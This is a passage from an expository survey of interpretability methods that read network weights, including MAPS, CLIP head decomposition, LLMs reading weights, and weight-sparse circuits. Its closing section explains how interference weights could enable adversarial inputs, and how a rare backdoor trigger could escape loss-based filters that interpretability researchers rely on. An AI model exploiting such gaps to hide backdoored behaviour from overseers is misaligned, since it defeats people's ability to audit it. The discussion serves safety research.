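Merullo and colleagues recovered most of a circuit from singular components, but they started from a head whose role they knew. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method that needs no such starting point and covers every head in a model. Elhelo and Geva applied it to six language models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each head, MAPS builds the kind of table that Elhage and colleagues read in one-layer models, which shows how much the head would promote each token if it attended fully to another. The method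 needs no text, but in all but the largest model it runs a small part of the model, because it first passes each token's vector through the first MLP.

Elhelo and Geva collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital, or a year and the year after it. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the head's top outputs for the first. They usually counted the top 10, or the top 25 in Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They say a head "implements" a relation if it scores at least 15%. For the 43 countries in the GPT-2 version, that means getting at least seven capitals right. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would put the right word in the top 10 about once in 5,000 pairs.

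Related words tend to have similar vectors, so even a meaningless matrix might link "France" to "Paris". As a control, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones whose entries had the same average and spread. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed the threshold for some relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models. Training therefore put these relations into the heads. But MAPS does not use the QK matrix, so it cannot show whether a head ever attends to a country when a capital would be useful.

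Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They counted how often each head's output promoted the paired word, and compared that frequency with the score from the weights. They did this once with each head forced to attend only to the last word, and once with its normal attention.

| Relation | GPT-2 XL, forced attention | GPT-2 XL, normal attention | Llama-3.1 8B, forced attention | Llama-3.1 8B, normal attention |
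|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Copying a name | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Word to its last letter | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The numbers are correlations across heads. When attention is forced, the weights usually predict a head's output well. With normal attention, the predictions remain good for some relations but get much worse for others, especially in GPT-2 XL. The prompts also favour the method, because they put a suitable word at the position where the head is writing. In ordinary text, there may be no suitable word nearby.

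A second experiment tested whether the models used these heads. In Pythia-12B, removing the 75 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads cut it only to 95%. Removing the 75 heads hardly changed performance on two unrelated tasks. These heads, as a group, therefore matter for producing capitals.

Removing other groups of heads did not reduce accuracy. In Llama-3.1 70B, accuracy was 98% after the researchers removed the 154 heads that scored highest for turning nouns into pronouns. In Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy at translating English words into Spanish rose from 94% to 97% after they removed 54 heads. Other components may have compensated. The heads may also act earlier in the prompt, which the test would have missed because the researchers removed their output only at the last position. In either case, analysis of the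 weights had identified heads that seemed able to do a task, but the model could do it without their output at that position.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS also identified all three main mover heads in the name-completion circuit, plus 21 other heads that copy names. Six of the 21 were backup heads, which contribute when the main heads are removed, as Kevin Wang and colleagues had found. A study of ordinary activations could easily miss a backup head that does little while the main heads are intact, but the head's weights show that it can copy names.

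To find operations that nobody had thought to look for, Elhelo and Geva used the language model GPT-4o to describe each head's most prominent mappings. It reported a pattern in 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, including one that maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" or "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases checked in a human study, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. Their method, MAPS, can only describe operations that map one token to another. GPT-4o found fewer patterns in early layers, possibly because those layers compute things that single tokens cannot express.

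### Putting an image model's weights into words

The model CLIP places pictures and captions in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. Earlier researchers described the attention heads in its image half by recording their outputs on a large set of pictures. This gives one description per head, which depends on the pictures in the set. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each head's OV matrix into singular components and describes each component separately.

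The method expresses the direction that a component writes as a weighted sum of a few phrases, each embedded by CLIP's text encoder in the space shared by images and text. The strongest component of one head was 0.31 of "pink red", 0.16 of "red telephone" and smaller amounts of other phrases about red. Another combined phrases about late December, winter clothes and bare trees. "Data-free" here means that the method uses no images, though it does run CLIP's text encoder on a list of phrases.

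The algorithm chooses phrases one at a time. It scores each phrase by how well it matches the part of the direction still unexplained, with a bonus for resembling the phrases already chosen. The bonus makes the lists easier to read, but it means a coherent list is weaker evidence that the component itself is coherent. Gentile and colleagues therefore also measured how well the phrases reproduced the original direction.

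As with MAPS, these descriptions cover what a head can write. Gentile and colleagues note in a footnote that how much it writes for a given picture also depends on attention and on how well the picture matches the direction the component reads. Their edits are better evidence of what the model uses, because strengthening or weakening chosen components made the model less sensitive to misleading cues and unsafe content, and improved its performance on some tasks. They chose the edits without using pictures, but needed pictures to test whether the edits worked.

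### Language models as readers of weights

General-purpose language models can now extract some information from raw weights without special training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, and Astra named the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. They also had Astra repair and write networks, though *Computation, not weight access* (2026) notes that Astra's edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated evaluation. The evidence is uneven, since some of the experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*.

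A correct answer may also come partly from memory. In the game experiment, the prompt explained what each network input represented. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, less help. It received the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, without dataset or class names. For one network, it correctly identified the dataset as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and noticed that outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 formed a group. These outputs are the vehicles in CIFAR-10's usual order.

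Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the group from the weights, but it named those outputs from memory, using their usual CIFAR-10 labels, which were now all wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these tests were single runs, and they don't show that Astra works the same way.

According to Ahmed, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or prone to flattery, but it could after inspecting their attention patterns. Kabra and colleagues' language model learned to multiply vectors by a network's weights, but could not combine these steps into a full MLP layer in a single pass. When ordinary code handled the steps in between, the model predicted the outputs of small transformers with 99% accuracy. But this is just a slow way of running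 the network, and it still needs an input.

### Networks built to be easier to read

Researchers can also change the network so that its weights reveal more. One option is the bilinear MLP, which Pearce and colleagues studied in 2024. Each of its neurons multiplies two readings of the stream, $w_i\cdot x$ and $v_i\cdot x$, and applies no other nonlinear function. If neuron $i$ writes along $o_i$, the layer's output in any direction $u$ is

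$$\sum_i (u\cdot o_i)(w_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x) = x^\top B_u\,x,$$

where $B_u$ is a symmetric matrix that anyone can compute from the weights. Like any symmetric matrix, it splits into perpendicular directions $q_k$ with strengths $\lambda_k$:

$$x^\top B_u\,x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(q_k\cdot x)^2.$$

This describes the layer exactly on every input, whereas a ReLU layer's matrix changes with the input.

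The formula is fixed, but its value still depends on the stream. Moving the stream by $\delta$ along a feature direction $f$ changes the output by

$$2\delta\,x^\top B_u f + \delta^2 f^\top B_u f.$$

The weights determine the second term, but the first also depends on $x$. Suppose the output is the product $ab$ of two entries of the stream. The matrix then has a strength of $\tfrac12$ for the direction in which $a$ and $b$ are equal, and $-\tfrac12$ for the direction in which they are opposite. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0, the two directions contribute 2.25 and $-2.25$, and changing $a$ has no effect on the output. If $b$ is 2, raising $a$ by 1 raises the output by 2. Bilinear layers do reduce the data needed to answer some questions. For example, the average output depends only on the average product of each pair of stream entries.

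Another option is to force most weights to be exactly zero, which makes it common, rather than rare, for a neuron to be unable to read a given feature. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code, with as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same loss. However, weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones.

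One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type, then an attention head finds the mark and copies the type. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that, with so few connections, researchers could eventually find such circuits without task data, but so far they have used task data to identify the nine.

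Understanding the mechanism of a second circuit helped researchers predict an error. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. When the researchers tested longer lists, the full model made this error.

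### Small circuits that the model may not use

A pruned circuit can perform a task in a way that the full model does not. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then pruned a model to perform a nonsense task, which was to continue phrases like "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, although such a rule would not have helped the model predict its training text. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 10 units.

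Circuits for sensible tasks could be wrong too. In one circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, while the same head attended strongly to the name in the full model. Some units also changed meaning. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the circuit.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. In those sentences, a model can get the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Many of the pruned circuits scored close to zero on these same-gender sentences, which means they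 had relied on the second name.

Drori blames the pruning method, which set removed units to zero, rather than sparse training. Gao and colleagues set removed units to their average values, which Drori suspects would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The results also show that using data is not enough to establish which circuits a model uses. Pruning found circuits that the weights made possible, but good performance on the same narrow data could not show that the model used them.

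### When a single weight matters

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies weights without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deleted individual nonzero weights from MLP layers, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a sample of text similar to its training data. A language model then wrote a rule describing those places. For example, deleting one weight changed predictions near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

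To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply. A good rule repairs most of the damage in the first case and little in the second:

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{share repaired where the rule applies},\; 1 - \text{share repaired elsewhere}).$$

If the shares are 80% and 10%, the score is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "always".

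| Model | Interpretable on one new sample | Reliably interpretable on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract says that 12% to 31% of weights in sparse models have a single short description, but only 10% to 15% passed the strictest test in the table. The gap between sparse and dense models is large in either case. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test. Even in networks designed to have readable weights, the researchers needed sample text to find out when each weight mattered, and the descriptions apply only to text like those samples.

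### Which inputs an explanation has to cover

Buck Shlegeris and Chris Olah disagree about the last limitation. Shlegeris, who devised the XOR example, doubts that anyone can understand a model without referring to the inputs it receives. He imagines a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in Python files, attends to Python keywords and writes nothing. Someone who listed its noun pairs would miss that it does nothing on code. Guo and colleagues later found a real head in Llama 2 that mattered for code but hardly at all for Wikipedia text.

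Olah agrees that researchers should use data, just as someone trying to understand an unfamiliar program would watch it run. But he thinks the main reason to understand a model is to learn whether it will be safe on inputs unlike those already tested. So he worries more about an explanation that holds on narrow data but fails elsewhere than about a general explanation with gaps.

Olah explained the difference by returning to the comparison with protein binding. A list of which proteins block others in practice is simpler than a table of binding strengths and shows what usually matters, but it can fail if a new protein is added. Someone who has the binding strengths and knows which proteins are present can work out the list, but the list does not give the binding strengths, so it does not help predict what an unfamiliar mixture will do.

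Olah also described his own attempt to work out how language models do arithmetic by studying only their behaviour on arithmetic expressions. A partial explanation began to emerge, but it failed when he went back to the full training data, because the components he had identified were also doing other things, and often mainly those. He calls this a casual investigation, so it is weak evidence about how often such explanations fail. The example also supports using broader data, since he found the mistake by running the model on more text.

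Shlegeris is right that a claim about which information a network uses needs an input distribution. Olah's point is about which distribution to choose. A sample of training text is sensible for explaining how a model usually completes sentences. For safety, the relevant inputs include ones that nobody has collected yet. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is a good example of what Olah wants. They found it using ordinary examples, but could predict a failure on longer lists because they understood the mechanism.

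### Rare inputs and attacks

Larger samples include more rare inputs but can still miss some. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent tokens, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused connections in 150 million tokens, which gives a bound of one token in 50 million. An event at that rate could still occur 20,000 times in a trillion tokens. Larger samples also don't fix a measure that ignores inhibition.

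An attacker can make a rare combination of features common. In the earlier five-feature example, the neuron's wrong response to features 2 and 5 doesn't increase the loss if those two never occur together in training, so nothing in training pushes the weights to correct it. Someone who writes a text that contains both can trigger the wrong response every time.

The effect can be much larger with many features. Suppose 100 irrelevant features are active with a strength of 1, and each has a virtual weight of either 0.036 or $-0.036$ on some later feature. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about $0.036\times\sqrt{100} = 0.36$. If an attacker chooses 100 features with positive weights, the sum is 3.6. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to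 make a network fail.

They nevertheless suggest that researchers may be able to ignore interference weights when studying alignment, which concerns whether a model has the aims its developers intended. If a model had learned to pursue a harmful aim, the connections responsible would presumably be real weights, which training had strengthened for a reason. Researchers could then concentrate on those weights and consider interference separately when they study attacks.

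Olah and colleagues think it likely, perhaps quite likely, that interference matters much less for alignment than real weights do, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. The answer could determine whether anyone can explain a whole model instead of one prompt at a time.

One reason for doubt is that the practical test for interference depends on average loss. Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs on one training token in 100 million, and a connection that serves the backdoor lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the benefit is 0.00000005 nats, or 1/2,000 of the rise in loss that Turner, Wu and Batson measured after deleting 45% of their small model's virtual weights. A filter based on average loss could therefore discard the connection a safety researcher was looking for.
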